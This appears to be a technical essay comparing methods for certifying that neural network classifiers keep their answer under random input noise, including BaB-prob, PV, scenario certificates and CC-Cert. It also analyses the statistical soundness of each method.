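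In the example, each y is a linear function of the noise, so the border between its two cases is a straight line. This is true only in the first layer. The sum entering a deeper neuron depends on the noise through earlier ReLUs, so the border between its cases may bend many times. BaB-prob uses linear bounds on that sum to build two flat-sided regions for each case, an inner one that lies within the case and an outer one that contains it. For y ≥ 0, the inner region contains the draws for which the lower bound on y is at least zero, and the outer region contains the draws for which the upper bound is at least zero. For y < 0, the upper bound defines the inner region and the lower bound defines the outer one.

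BaB-prob then computes a lower and an upper value for the probability of keeping the answer in each case. The lower value is the probability that the noise lands in the inner region and the lower bound on the margin is positive. The upper value uses the outer region and the upper bound on the margin. Let L and U be the sums of the lower and upper values over all current cases. BaB-prob certifies the network if L ≥ 1 − δ and rejects it if U < 1 − δ. Otherwise, it takes the case with the widest gap between its two values, splits one more neuron there, recomputes the linear bounds under the new constraint, and updates L and U.

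Inner regions can leave gaps between them. Because the sums count successes, a draw that falls into a gap does not count towards L, and BaB-prob treats it as a possible failure. Summing failures over the inner regions would miss such a draw and could produce a false certificate. Outer regions can overlap, which only makes U too large.

For BaB-prob to be sound, L ≤ 1 − p ≤ U must hold at every step. The linear bounds for a deep layer hold only where the constraints on the earlier layers are satisfied, so Wang and Tsiotras argue layer by layer. The bounds on the first layer hold throughout the ball. A draw that passes the inner test for the first layer therefore satisfies the true constraints there, which makes the bounds on the second layer valid for this draw, and so on up to the margin. Every inner region thus lies inside its true case, and the same induction shows that every true case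 lies inside its outer region. The true cases do not overlap and together cover the ball, so summing over the cases preserves the inequalities.

BaB-prob is complete because a network has finitely many neurons to split. Once a case contains no uncertain neuron, its bounds involve no lines, and its lower and upper values coincide. If this holds for every case, then L = U = 1 − p and one of the two stopping conditions is met. The argument works even if p = δ. It extends to other piecewise linear activations, but not to smooth ones such as tanh, which no finite number of splits makes linear.

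A complete method can still be slow, because n uncertain neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. A network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons has up to 1,536 uncertain neurons, so verification is practical only if it reaches an answer after a tiny fraction of the possible splits.

### Which neuron to split

Splitting a deep neuron can introduce a new source of looseness. For some draws, the lower bound on y is negative and the upper bound is not, so the bounds do not determine y's sign. These draws lie in both outer regions but neither inner one. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such a draw the neuron's *uncertainty level* and propose two rules based on it.

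The first, BaB-prob-ordered, always splits an uncertain neuron in the earliest layer that still has one. All earlier layers are then linear within the case, so the bounds on y coincide and the uncertainty level is zero. However, the rule ignores how much each neuron affects the margin. In a convolutional network, one layer can contain tens of thousands of neurons, and the rule may split many irrelevant ones before it reaches the next layer.

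The second rule, BaB+BaBSR-prob, uses a score from worst-case verification, called BaBSR, to estimate how much a split would raise the lower bound on the margin. It goes through the uncertain neurons from the highest score down and splits the first whose uncertainty level is at most 0.01. The neuron that the ordered rule would choose always qualifies, so there is always one to split. BaB+BaBSR-prob needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than the ordered rule on convolutional networks, but the ordered rule usually needed fewer on fully connected networks, particularly in the harder cases.

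Other methods split ReLUs to measure a probability before BaB-prob, although its paper presents it as the first of this kind. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) and *PREMAP* (2024) fill the set of inputs that lead to a required output with polytopes, and compare the set's volume with that of the whole input region. For uniform noise this ratio is a probability, and both papers state that the method is sound and complete with ReLU splitting. BaB-prob adds the extension to other noise distributions and the two rules.

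### Splitting the input instead

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduced PV, a verifier that divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to compute bounds on the margin in each one. If the lower bound is at least zero, no input in the box changes the network's answer, and if the upper bound is negative, every input does. In either case, PV adds the box's probability to the corresponding total. It halves any other box along one coordinate. PV works on the most probable undecided boxes first, many at a time.

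When the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each available in closed form. Correlated Gaussian noise reduces to this case because it is a linear transformation of independent noise, and that transformation can be added to the network as an extra first layer.

In the example above, PV can certify the 10% tolerance with five well-chosen halvings. The boxes still undecided or failing then cover the region where z₁ ≥ −0.5 and z₂ ≥ 0.75, which holds 9.4% of the noise. Further halving would bring this figure closer to 8.6% but never to it, because part of the failure region's edge is slanted and no finite set of boxes fills it exactly. PV is nevertheless complete under two mild conditions: the margin is exactly zero with probability zero, and p differs from δ. As the boxes shrink, CROWN's bounds converge to the true margin, and the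 undecided probability goes to zero. If p = δ, the two totals can approach the tolerance forever without showing whether it is met.

Which kind of split works better depends largely on the number of inputs. Halving every coordinate once takes 2⁵ = 32 boxes for five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for an MNIST image. Each halving also achieves little on an image. If a first-layer neuron weights all 784 pixels equally, halving the range of one pixel narrows the range of y by only 0.06%. Splitting the neuron itself makes it linear at once, whatever the number of inputs. With five inputs, splitting the inputs works better, because a few halvings narrow the ranges of all the neurons together, while BaB-prob has to deal with uncertain neurons one by one. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), which extends *PREMAP*, also uses ReLU splitting because input splitting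 performs less well on larger input domains.

In PV's own tests, running time rose steeply with the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues checked the fairness of income predictors trained on US census data. For networks with ten hidden neurons, PV took under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, it took about as long for a network of 10,000 neurons as for one of 10, though the larger networks predicted no better and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

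PV does well on the ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark from a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For one of them, PV showed within ten seconds that between 0.17% and 2.92% of inputs violate a safety property. After an hour, it had narrowed that range to between 1.12% and 1.75%. The exact share, which another tool took almost nine hours to compute, is 1.43%. A user who only needs to know whether the share is below 3% could stop after ten seconds.

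### Boxes that follow the decision boundary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to decide where to split a box, whereas halving it in the middle ignores where inputs change from safe to unsafe. Their method draws points in the most probable undecided box and, if it finds both safe and unsafe ones, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts a value by repeatedly splitting the input space at a threshold on one coordinate. The leaves of the tree are boxes, which the paper calls probabilistic hulls, and CROWN checks each of them.

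The samples affect only where the cuts are placed. A badly placed cut slows the method but cannot produce a false certificate, so the bounds have no probability of error. The method also correctly handles Gaussian noise that falls outside the region under study, by covering a large bounded region and counting the probability outside it as neither safe nor unsafe. This avoids PROVEN's mistake.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method finished in 47 to 386 seconds and left between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points undecided. Plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine. Li and colleagues cite PV for this baseline, but their version always halves the longest side, while PV chose the side in its own experiments by estimating how much each cut would improve the bounds. The comparison therefore shows the value of well-placed cuts, but it does not establish that hulls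 outperform PV when PV selects its cuts this way.

Even with better cuts, the method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided probability ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points.

### How many cases each verifier settled

Wang and Tsiotras compared PROVEN, PV and both versions of BaB-prob under Gaussian noise. Each verifier had 120 seconds to decide whether the network keeps its answer with probability at least 95% (δ = 5%). For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used 30 correctly classified training images per network. They scaled the noise so that 99.7% of it falls within a radius of 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. A certificate for the noise inside the radius implies one for the full Gaussian with δ = 5.3%, so the remaining 0.3% matters little at this tolerance. The other networks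 come from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for neural network verifiers. The table gives the share of cases that each verifier settled, with either a positive or a negative verdict.

| Network or benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
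| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 784 | 23.3% | 0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

On the six-layer MNIST network, BaB-prob-ordered settled all 30 cases, taking six seconds on average, while PROVEN settled seven. A longer time limit would not help PROVEN, because it finishes in under 0.2 seconds and cannot use the remaining time. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, BaB-prob settled ten cases and PROVEN settled one, so BaB-prob also leaves most cases unsettled when the network is large. With 30 images, a difference of 3.3 percentage points is one image.

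PV mostly did better on networks with fewer inputs. It settled almost all of the ACAS Xu cases, about twice as many as BaB-prob, and few or none of the image cases in the table. The exception is the cersyve networks, where BaB-prob did better even though they have at most five inputs. PV may also have done worse because Wang and Tsiotras mostly ran it with four or eight boxes at a time, although its speed depends on processing large batches in parallel. Larger batches could have helped on the small networks, but not on those with 784 inputs.

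Another limitation of the image tests is that the verifiers considered only one randomly chosen rival class for each image. Success rates would probably be lower for all nine rivals together.

Wang and Tsiotras also included an older verifier as a baseline, from *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019). In that paper, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas take an ellipsoid that contains the noise with probability at least 1 − δ and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same at every point in it. They describe each ReLU by linear and quadratic constraints, such as σ(y) ≥ y and σ(y)² = y·σ(y), and search for a proof with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. The method needs only the mean and covariance of the noise, because Chebyshev's inequality gives a suitable, though larger, ellipsoid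 for any distribution.

Requiring the answer to hold everywhere in an ellipsoid that contains 95% of the noise turns the probabilistic question into a worst-case one, and loses most of the benefit of the noise being random. Suppose the margin is linear, with value μ at the clean input and weights A, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each of 784 coordinates. For the network to keep its answer with probability 95%, μ must be at least 1.64s‖A‖₂. The ellipsoid in this case is a ball of radius 29.2s, so the method requires μ ≥ 29.2s‖A‖₂, almost 18 times as much.

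It also scales poorly. Fazlyab and colleagues demonstrated it on networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of at most 50 neurons. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests, it decided no case beyond the toy networks, usually because it ran out of memory or time. On 60 toy problems, it certified none of the 49 that were true, while PV and both versions of BaB-prob decided all 60 correctly.

### The case probabilities are estimates

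The proofs of soundness and completeness assume that BaB-prob uses the exact probability of each region. The regions have slanted faces, and their probabilities generally have no closed form. Boetius and colleagues gave this as the reason neuron splitting is difficult for probabilistic verification. Under Gaussian noise, a region's probability is the probability that several correlated Gaussian variables all have the right sign, which is slow to compute when there are many variables. In the experiments, BaB-prob therefore estimated each probability from 100,000 random draws, so its verdicts can be wrong by chance and are not strict proofs.

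Wang and Tsiotras derive a confidence level from Bernstein's inequality, which resembles Hoeffding's but also uses the variance. Let L̂ be the estimate of L, N the number of draws per case, and V the sum of q(1 − q) over the cases, where q is the true lower value of a case. The error rate of a certificate is then

α = exp( −N(L̂ − 0.95)² / (2V + ⅔(L̂ − 0.95)) ).

If α was above 10⁻⁴, BaB-prob kept splitting until α fell to that level or time ran out. By this formula, over 99.5% of the settled cases reached a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴. The rest were also counted as successes.

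The formula does not fully justify this figure, because V depends on the true values and the authors use estimates instead. This is easy to fix. V is at most L, so it is below 0.95 whenever a certificate would be false, and setting V = 0.95 in the formula still gives α ≤ 10⁻⁴ once L̂ reaches 96.4%. A more serious problem is that the inequality applies to a set of cases fixed in advance, but BaB-prob chooses which cases to split based on the estimates and stops when their sum is high enough. Both steps favour estimates that are too high by chance, so the true error rate can exceed α.

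A user could fix this by freezing the final cases and drawing fresh noise. Because the inner regions do not overlap, the user can count the new draws that land in any of them with a positive lower bound on the margin, then apply the exact binomial test. But every draw that passes this check also leaves the network's answer unchanged, so running the network on the same draws would give at least as many successes without any splitting. At δ = 5% and α = 10⁻⁴, the binomial test certifies a network after 180 draws without a failure. With 100,000 draws, the number BaB-prob uses for a single estimate, the test allows 4,700 failures. Wang and Tsiotras used direct sampling to establish the correct answers for their toy networks.

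So for a user who accepts a statistical guarantee, BaB-prob as tested has no advantage over sampling the network directly. It could offer a certificate with no error rate if it used proven bounds on the case probabilities instead of estimates. PV and the probabilistic hulls already have such bounds for boxes, apart from floating-point rounding, which Boetius and colleagues do not address. Computing them in BaB-prob would add time for every case, and the success rates above do not show how many problems it would then settle within 120 seconds.

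## How scenario certificates bound the output from random samples

A scenario certificate needs only the network's outputs. The user feeds the network noisy copies of the input, and the method uses the outputs to find a region where new outputs will almost always fall. If the answer stays the same throughout that region, the method certifies the network. The statistics come from the scenario approach, which control engineers use to replace a condition on a probability with one condition for each of a finite number of random samples, called scenarios.

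Anderson and Sojoudi applied this approach to neural networks in two 2020 papers. In the earlier paper, they fit a set, such as a ball, around the sampled outputs. In the later one, *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, they worked directly with the sampled margins. They combined the two methods in one framework in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2022).

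### From a chance constraint to sampled constraints

Let Y be the vector of class scores at the noisy input. Choose a family of sets H(θ) in the space of scores, where θ lists the adjustable parameters. For a network with two outputs, H(θ) could be a disk, and θ would hold the two coordinates of its centre and its radius. Let r(θ) be the smallest margin at any point of H(θ). The ideal certificate solves

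maximise r(θ) subject to P( Y ∈ H(θ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the maximum is at least zero, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the noise leads to outputs with a nonnegative margin, so p ≤ δ. A condition on a probability, like this one, is called a chance constraint. It is hard to handle because there is no formula for the probability with a deep network, and the values of θ that satisfy the constraint usually form a nonconvex set.

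The scenario approach draws n noisy inputs, computes their outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and solves

maximise r(θ) subject to yⱼ ∈ H(θ) for j = 1, …, n.

The problem now involves only n points and not the network. For a disk, each constraint requires a point's distance from the centre to be at most the radius. This constraint is convex in θ however irregular the network is.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give the number of samples that makes the replacement safe:

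n ≥ (2/δ) · ( ln(1/α) + D ).

Here δ is the tolerance, α is the error rate, and D is the number of parameters in θ. With probability at least 1 − α over the n draws, the fitted set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem requires independent draws from the stated noise distribution and a sampled problem that is convex in θ and has a solution. It applies to any network, any type of noise and any number of inputs.

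For a disk (D = 3) with δ = 5% and α = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 40 × (11.51 + 3), or 581 draws. It is a simplification of a sharper condition that Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved:

P( Bin(n, δ) ≤ D − 1 ) ≤ α.

Under this condition 324 draws are enough.

The number of parameters, D, matters because at most D samples determine the solution of a convex problem. For example, two or three points determine the smallest disk around a cloud of points, and removing any other point leaves the disk unchanged. If the disk missed more than a fraction δ of the outputs, all the remaining samples would have had to land inside it by chance. Without convexity, every sample can affect the solution. A set of n tiny balls, one around each sampled output, satisfies all the constraints but may contain almost no new outputs.

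### The smallest sampled margin

The later 2020 paper needs only one parameter, a lower limit on the margin. The highest limit that satisfies all the sampled constraints is M, the smallest margin among the n draws.

The probability that a new draw falls below M is at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the lowest. This probability is an average over all possible sets of n draws, while the error rate α concerns the sets in which M is too high.

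Let t be the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If M ≤ t, a new margin falls below M with probability at most δ, as required. M can exceed t only if all n margins do, and each does so with probability at most 1 − δ. Therefore

P( M > t ) ≤ (1 − δ)ⁿ.

This is Campi and Garatti's condition with D = 1, and it gives the minimum number of draws for a black-box method. For δ = 1% and α = 10⁻⁴, that minimum is 917. Anderson and Sojoudi use the simplified formula, which requires 2,043.

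For the earlier linear margin 5 + z₁ + … + z₁₀₀ with uniform noise of radius 0.1, the true value of t at δ = 1% is 3.66, and the smallest of 917 sampled margins is typically about 3.2. The minimum keeps falling as n grows, so more draws bring the certified margin closer to t only if the analyst may discard the lowest margins. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) discusses a version of the scenario approach that discards k samples. With one parameter, the (k + 1)-th smallest margin is a valid limit if P( Bin(n, δ) ≤ k ) ≤ α. An analyst with 10,000 draws can discard the 60 lowest margins and certify about 3.55.

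The analyst must fix k before seeing the margins. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an earlier paper broke this rule by setting the tolerance from the observed number of violations. They correct this by dividing α by n + 1, so the guarantee holds for every possible number of violations at once.

### What a margin adds to a count of failures

M is nonnegative exactly when no draw changes the answer, so with the same draws, the method certifies the same networks as the Clopper–Pearson test does after no failures. The method also provides the value of M, which can extend the certificate to a slightly altered network. For example, if storing the weights at lower precision changes each score by at most 1, it lowers a margin by at most 2. A certified margin of 10 for the original network then certifies a margin of 8 for the compressed one, without new samples.

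In Anderson and Sojoudi's tests of an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, all ten images passed at noise radii of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but the certified margin fell from 14.1 to 12.3 to 10.3, a difference that a pass-or-fail test would not show. At radius 0.5, only two images passed. Margins are not comparable between networks, however, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its margins by ten without changing its answers.

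### Results on image classifiers

The MNIST networks came from the PROVEN paper. Anderson and Sojoudi added uniform noise to ten images per network and considered one randomly chosen rival class for each. With α = 10⁻⁵, they drew 25,026 samples for a tolerance of 0.1%, 251 for 10% and 101 for 25%. The table gives average certified margins at the 0.1% tolerance.

| Network | Worst-case radius (CROWN) | PROVEN, radius 0.1 | Sampled, radius 0.1 | Sampled, radius 0.5 | Images certified by sampling at 0.5 |
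|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | 0.027 | −42.1 | 10.3 | −7.2 | 20% |
| 3×[20] | 0.022 | −114.8 | 12.6 | −9.4 | 0% |
| 2×[1024] | 0.032 | −77.5 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 3×[1024] | 0.024 | −729.2 | 31.1 | 6.9 | 80% |

At radius 0.1, sampling certified every image, and the 25,026 draws took less than 2.5 seconds on a laptop. For the two small networks, the exact worst-case radius averages about 0.07, so the noise covered by these certificates includes inputs that change the network's answer. By the exact condition, 25,026 draws without a failure certify a tolerance of 0.046%, less than half the tolerance stated in the paper.

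The paper also counts a radius of 0.5 as certified for the two large networks because the *average* margin is positive, although two of the ten images failed for each network. This radius is about 20 times the worst-case radius for the deeper network.

The comparison with PROVEN is unreliable at small radii. For the 2×[20] network at radius 0.01, PROVEN's average bound at the 25% tolerance is 24.9, so three quarters of the draws should have a margin at least that high. But the smallest of 101 sampled margins averages 14.3, and the smallest of 25,026 averages 14.1. Since the minimum barely changes with so many more draws, typical margins are probably close to 14 too. The two sets of results may therefore be for different images, rival classes or score scales. At large radii the gap is far too wide for these differences to explain, and PROVEN's linear bounds are known to loosen there. For randomly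 generated linear classifiers, which need no such bounds, the two methods gave similar margins and failed at the same radii.

Anderson and Sojoudi also searched for the largest certifiable radius by bisection and reported one nearly 50 times as large as PROVEN's. They drew fresh samples at each step, but the theorem covers only one fixed radius, not the whole search. To cover a planned search of 20 steps, an analyst can run each step at an error rate of α/20, which takes about 26% more samples at α = 10⁻⁵.

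To cover all rival classes, the 2022 paper splits both δ and α among them and draws separate samples for each. With ten classes and the settings above, this takes 264,783 draws per rival, or 2.4 million in total. But the argument for M works for any number computed from the output, including the smallest margin over all rivals. An analyst who records this smallest margin for each draw doesn't need to split δ and α, so the original 25,026 draws are enough.

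For deep networks, Anderson and Sojoudi propose replacing the later layers with linear bounds. In tests on networks with up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by up to nearly two orders of magnitude without changing the number of draws. The variant requires access to the network's weights, and the linear bounds make the result looser, a problem that also limits PROVEN.

### When the set fits the outputs badly

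A set that contains nearly all the outputs can still fail to certify a safe network, because it also contains points that the network never produces. Anderson and Sojoudi give an example with two inputs and two outputs, where each output is the ReLU of one input. The noise is uniform over a diamond centred at (1, 0), so the outputs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so every point in the triangle is safe.

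The smallest disk around the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It reaches down to −1, well into the unsafe region, so it certifies nothing. A larger disk with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25 does better, because it still contains the triangle and its lowest point is exactly −0.5. Raising the centre further brings the lowest point closer to zero, the true minimum.

The earlier 2020 method therefore maximises r(θ) minus a penalty on the size of the set. In one experiment, a neural network controlled a ten-node system whose communication links failed at random, and the first state variable had to end above −0.05. With 581 draws and no penalty, the certified distance from the unsafe region was 0.0058. A moderate penalty gave a much smaller disk and a distance of 0.0054. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the distance was −0.0061 and the certificate failed.

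Without a penalty, fitting a disk does not improve the certificate. The disk's smallest margin cannot exceed M, because the disk has to contain the sample with that margin. A large enough disk that touches this sample from the safe side contains all the others, so its smallest margin is M unless several samples tie. The extra parameters only raise the number of draws required. A ball in the score space of a ten-class network has 11 parameters and needs 45,026 draws, while the smallest margin needs 25,026. Fitting a set is worthwhile when the user wants to know where the outputs lie or to check many safety conditions on one set without splitting δ among them.

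More flexible shapes fit better but need more draws. The library *DaDRA* (2021) fits stretched and rotated balls, which have 65 parameters in ten dimensions and would need 153,026 draws at the same settings. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the scenario approach to fit a linear model of the network around the input. This model shows how the scores respond to each input coordinate, but it fits badly once the network curves noticeably within the noise radius. In Anderson and Sojoudi's test on a small network at radius 0.4, the smallest sampled margin still gave a certificate on average, but the linear model did not.

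Testing a set on fresh samples gives a valid bound even if the set is nonconvex, because the set is fixed before the test. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) fit a nonconvex set to some of the samples and apply the exact binomial test to the rest. They simulated 3,000 end states of a chaotic oscillator, used half for fitting and half for testing, and bounded the probability of landing outside the set by 1.8% at α = 10⁻⁹ in about 15 seconds. A scenario bound for nonconvex sets that used all 3,000 samples for fitting gave 3.5% and took 22 minutes.

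A poor fit then weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Fitting the set to only ten samples raised the bound to 77.6%. To certify a classifier, an analyst can use the region where every margin is nonnegative as the fixed set. This set needs no fitting, and the test only requires counting the samples whose outputs fall outside it.

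## How CC-Cert estimates the tail of the output change

CC-Cert is another black-box sampling method and uses no linear bounds. It needs only the class probabilities that a network returns for randomly transformed copies of an input, so it applies to any network and to any functional perturbation, such as rotation, blur or a change of brightness. It measures how far the output moves for each copy and extrapolates from these distances to changes too rare to appear in the sample.

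With this extrapolation, Pautov and colleagues certify tolerances as small as 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 draws per image, while the exact binomial test would need billions. The method needs fewer draws because it makes an assumption about how the distances are distributed, but that assumption does not hold when failures are rare.

### Changes smaller than half the gap

Most classifiers convert their scores into class probabilities, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Let π₁ be the largest class probability at the clean input x₀ and π₂ the second largest. Half the gap between them is

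h = (π₁ − π₂)/2.

For a randomly transformed input, let D be the largest change, up or down, in any class probability. CC-Cert relies on a lemma that the answer does not change if D < h.

To prove it, let c be the original class and k any other class. The transformation lowers the probability of c by less than h, so it stays above π₁ − h. The probability of k was at most π₂ and rises by less than h, so it stays below π₂ + h. Both limits equal (π₁ + π₂)/2, so c is still ahead of k. It follows that

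p ≤ P( D ≥ h ).

D can exceed h even when the predicted class stays the same, so CC-Cert is cautious. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to four classes, so that h = 0.1. If a transformation moves 0.15 from the third class to the fourth, the first class still has the highest probability, but D is 0.15 and CC-Cert treats the draw as a possible failure. It does the same when a transformation makes the network much more confident in its original answer. PRoA relies on the same lemma as CC-Cert.

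### The Chernoff–Cramér bound

The next step bounds P(D ≥ h) by an average. Take any number t > 0. (Here t is a free parameter, not a rival class.) Since the exponential function is increasing, D ≥ h exactly when e^{t(D − h)} ≥ 1. This quantity is never negative, so it is at least 1 when D ≥ h and at least 0 otherwise. Taking expected values gives

P( D ≥ h ) ≤ E[ e^{t(D − h)} ].

This is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. It holds for every t > 0, so one can choose the t that minimizes the right-hand side. A larger t reduces the contribution of draws with D below h and increases that of draws with D above h.

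Consider a network with two classes that returns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at x₀, so that h = 0.4. One transformation in 10,000 swaps the two probabilities, which makes D = 0.8, and all the others leave the output exactly as it was. The violation probability is then p = 10⁻⁴, and the bound is

0.9999 · e^{−0.4t} + 0.0001 · e^{0.4t}.

The bound is smallest at t ≈ 11.5, where it equals 2%. This is valid but 200 times the true value. Even an analyst who knew the expected value exactly could not use it to certify this network at a tolerance of 1%.

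### Thirty batches of 200 draws

The expected value is unknown, so CC-Cert replaces it with sample averages. For one image, the algorithm draws 200 random transformations, runs the network on each transformed image and records D. It then computes the average of e^{t(D − h)} for each of 500 values of t and keeps the smallest average. It repeats this for 30 batches in total, takes the largest of the 30 results and divides it by 0.9. If the final number is at most δ, CC-Cert certifies the image.

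An average that is too low by chance could produce a false certificate. Taking the largest batch result and dividing by 0.9 are both safeguards against this. The theorem of Pautov and colleagues says how well they work for a fixed t. Let B₁, …, B₃₀ be the batch averages at that t, let μ be their common expected value, and let C be the coefficient of variation of e^{tD}, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Then

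P( max(B₁, …, B₃₀)/0.9 < μ ) ≤ ( 1 / (1 + 200 · 0.1²/C²) )³⁰.

The proof uses an inequality that Paley and Zygmund published in 1930. In the form needed here, a random quantity with mean μ and variance v falls below 0.9μ with probability at most v/(v + 0.01μ²). An average of 200 draws has variance C²μ²/200, and substituting this gives the fraction in parentheses. The final number is too low only if all 30 batch averages are below 0.9μ. The batches are independent, so the fraction is raised to the 30th power.

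Pautov and colleagues assume that C is near 1. The fraction is then 1/3, and the claimed error rate is 3⁻³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

### A network that fails once in 10,000 draws

In the two-class example, all 6,000 draws miss the failure with probability

0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Every recorded D is then zero, and each batch average equals e^{−0.4t}, which falls towards zero as t grows. Its lowest value depends only on the largest t the algorithm tries. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) uses CC-Cert to compare compressed networks and spreads 500 intervals of t logarithmically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴. At t = 10⁴ the average is e^{−4000}, which a computer rounds to zero. CC-Cert therefore certifies a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ for a network that fails a million times as often as that. The probability of such an error is 0.55, not the claimed 5 ×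 10⁻¹⁵.

If exactly one of the 6,000 draws hits the failure, the batch that contains it has an observed failure rate of 1 in 200 and a smallest average of 14.1%, and CC-Cert returns a bound of 15.7%. So for the same network, the method returns either practically zero or at least 15.7%. At an error rate of 3⁻³⁰, the exact binomial test gives an upper limit of 0.55% after no failures and 0.61% after one.

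This is all consistent with the theorem, because C is far from 1. It is about 50 at t = 11.5 and approaches 100 at the larger values of t that the algorithm picks when the sample contains no failures. With C = 100, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 99.4%. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ with batches of the same size would take 9.2 million draws, about 100 times as many as the exact binomial test needs for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

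Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, describe the general problem, which also arises in statistical physics. When t is large, the largest value in the sample dominates an average of exponentials, so the average carries little information about the distribution. For a bounded quantity whose density falls linearly to zero at its maximum, their analysis implies that the largest usable t grows only as the square root of the number of draws. With 200 draws and a range of about 1, the largest usable t is in the tens, while He and Chen's values of t go up to 10,000.

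### Whether the assumption can be checked

The value of C has to come from outside the sample, because the sample cannot show that C is large. In the 55% of runs that miss the failure, all 6,000 values of e^{tD} are identical, so their sample coefficient of variation is zero. A network that never fails, for which C is zero, would give the same result.

One could try to drop the assumption by using the fact that D lies between 0 and 1. This confines e^{tD} to the range from 1 to eᵗ, and the largest coefficient of variation possible in that range is

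(eᵗ − 1)/(2e^{t/2}) = sinh(t/2).

The value of sinh(t/2) is at most 1 only when t ≤ 1.76. The Chernoff–Cramér bound is at least e^{−th}, and h is at most one half, so for these values of t the bound is at least 41%. The theorem is therefore safe for every network only where the bound is too large to be useful. At t = 58, the smallest value that could certify 10⁻¹⁰ in the two-class example, sinh(t/2) is about 2 × 10¹².

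For some transformations there are other reasons for confidence. When an image is rotated by a random angle between −10° and 10°, the output usually changes gradually with the angle, and 6,000 random angles leave no untested interval wider than about 0.03°. The samples could miss a failure between two neighboring angles only if the network's class probabilities moved past half the gap and back again within that interval. That is unlikely for most networks, and an analyst who could prove a limit on how fast the probabilities change with the angle could rule it out. This argument does not use the coefficient of variation. It depends on smoothness and on having only one random parameter, so it gives little reassurance for noise that changes every pixel independently, where 6,000 draws cover almost none of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

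### The choice of t

The theorem assumes t is fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses the best t for each batch from the draws themselves. The smallest of 500 averages is more likely to be too low than any one average chosen beforehand. Even if C equals 1 for all 500 values of t, the theorem's argument allows each average to fall below 90% of its mean with probability up to 1/3. Adding these 500 probabilities gives an upper bound far above 1 for a single batch, and raising it to the 30th power keeps it above 1. The theorem therefore gives no error rate for the algorithm as run. Choosing t from the draws probably raises the error rate much less than this sum suggests, because the 500 averages come from the same draws and tend to be too low together.

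This defect has two easy fixes. The first is to require all 30 batches to use the same t. A false certificate then requires some t at which every batch average is too low, which has probability at most 500 × 3⁻³⁰, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹². The second is to choose t on a separate batch and discard that batch, so that the theorem applies unchanged. Both fixes still require C to be near 1.

### What 6,000 draws do establish

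If CC-Cert certifies a tolerance below 0.56%, none of the 6,000 draws moved a class probability by h or more. A single draw with D ≥ h would have a term e^{t(D − h)} of at least 1 for every t, which would make its batch average at least 1/200 and the final number at least 0.56%. If instead D is at least 0.0023 below h in every draw, then at t = 10⁴ each term is at most e^{−23}, and CC-Cert certifies a tolerance of about 10⁻¹⁰. With a range of t as wide as He and Chen's, CC-Cert in effect checks that no draw comes within about 0.002 of the half-gap, and the distribution of D below that point hardly matters.

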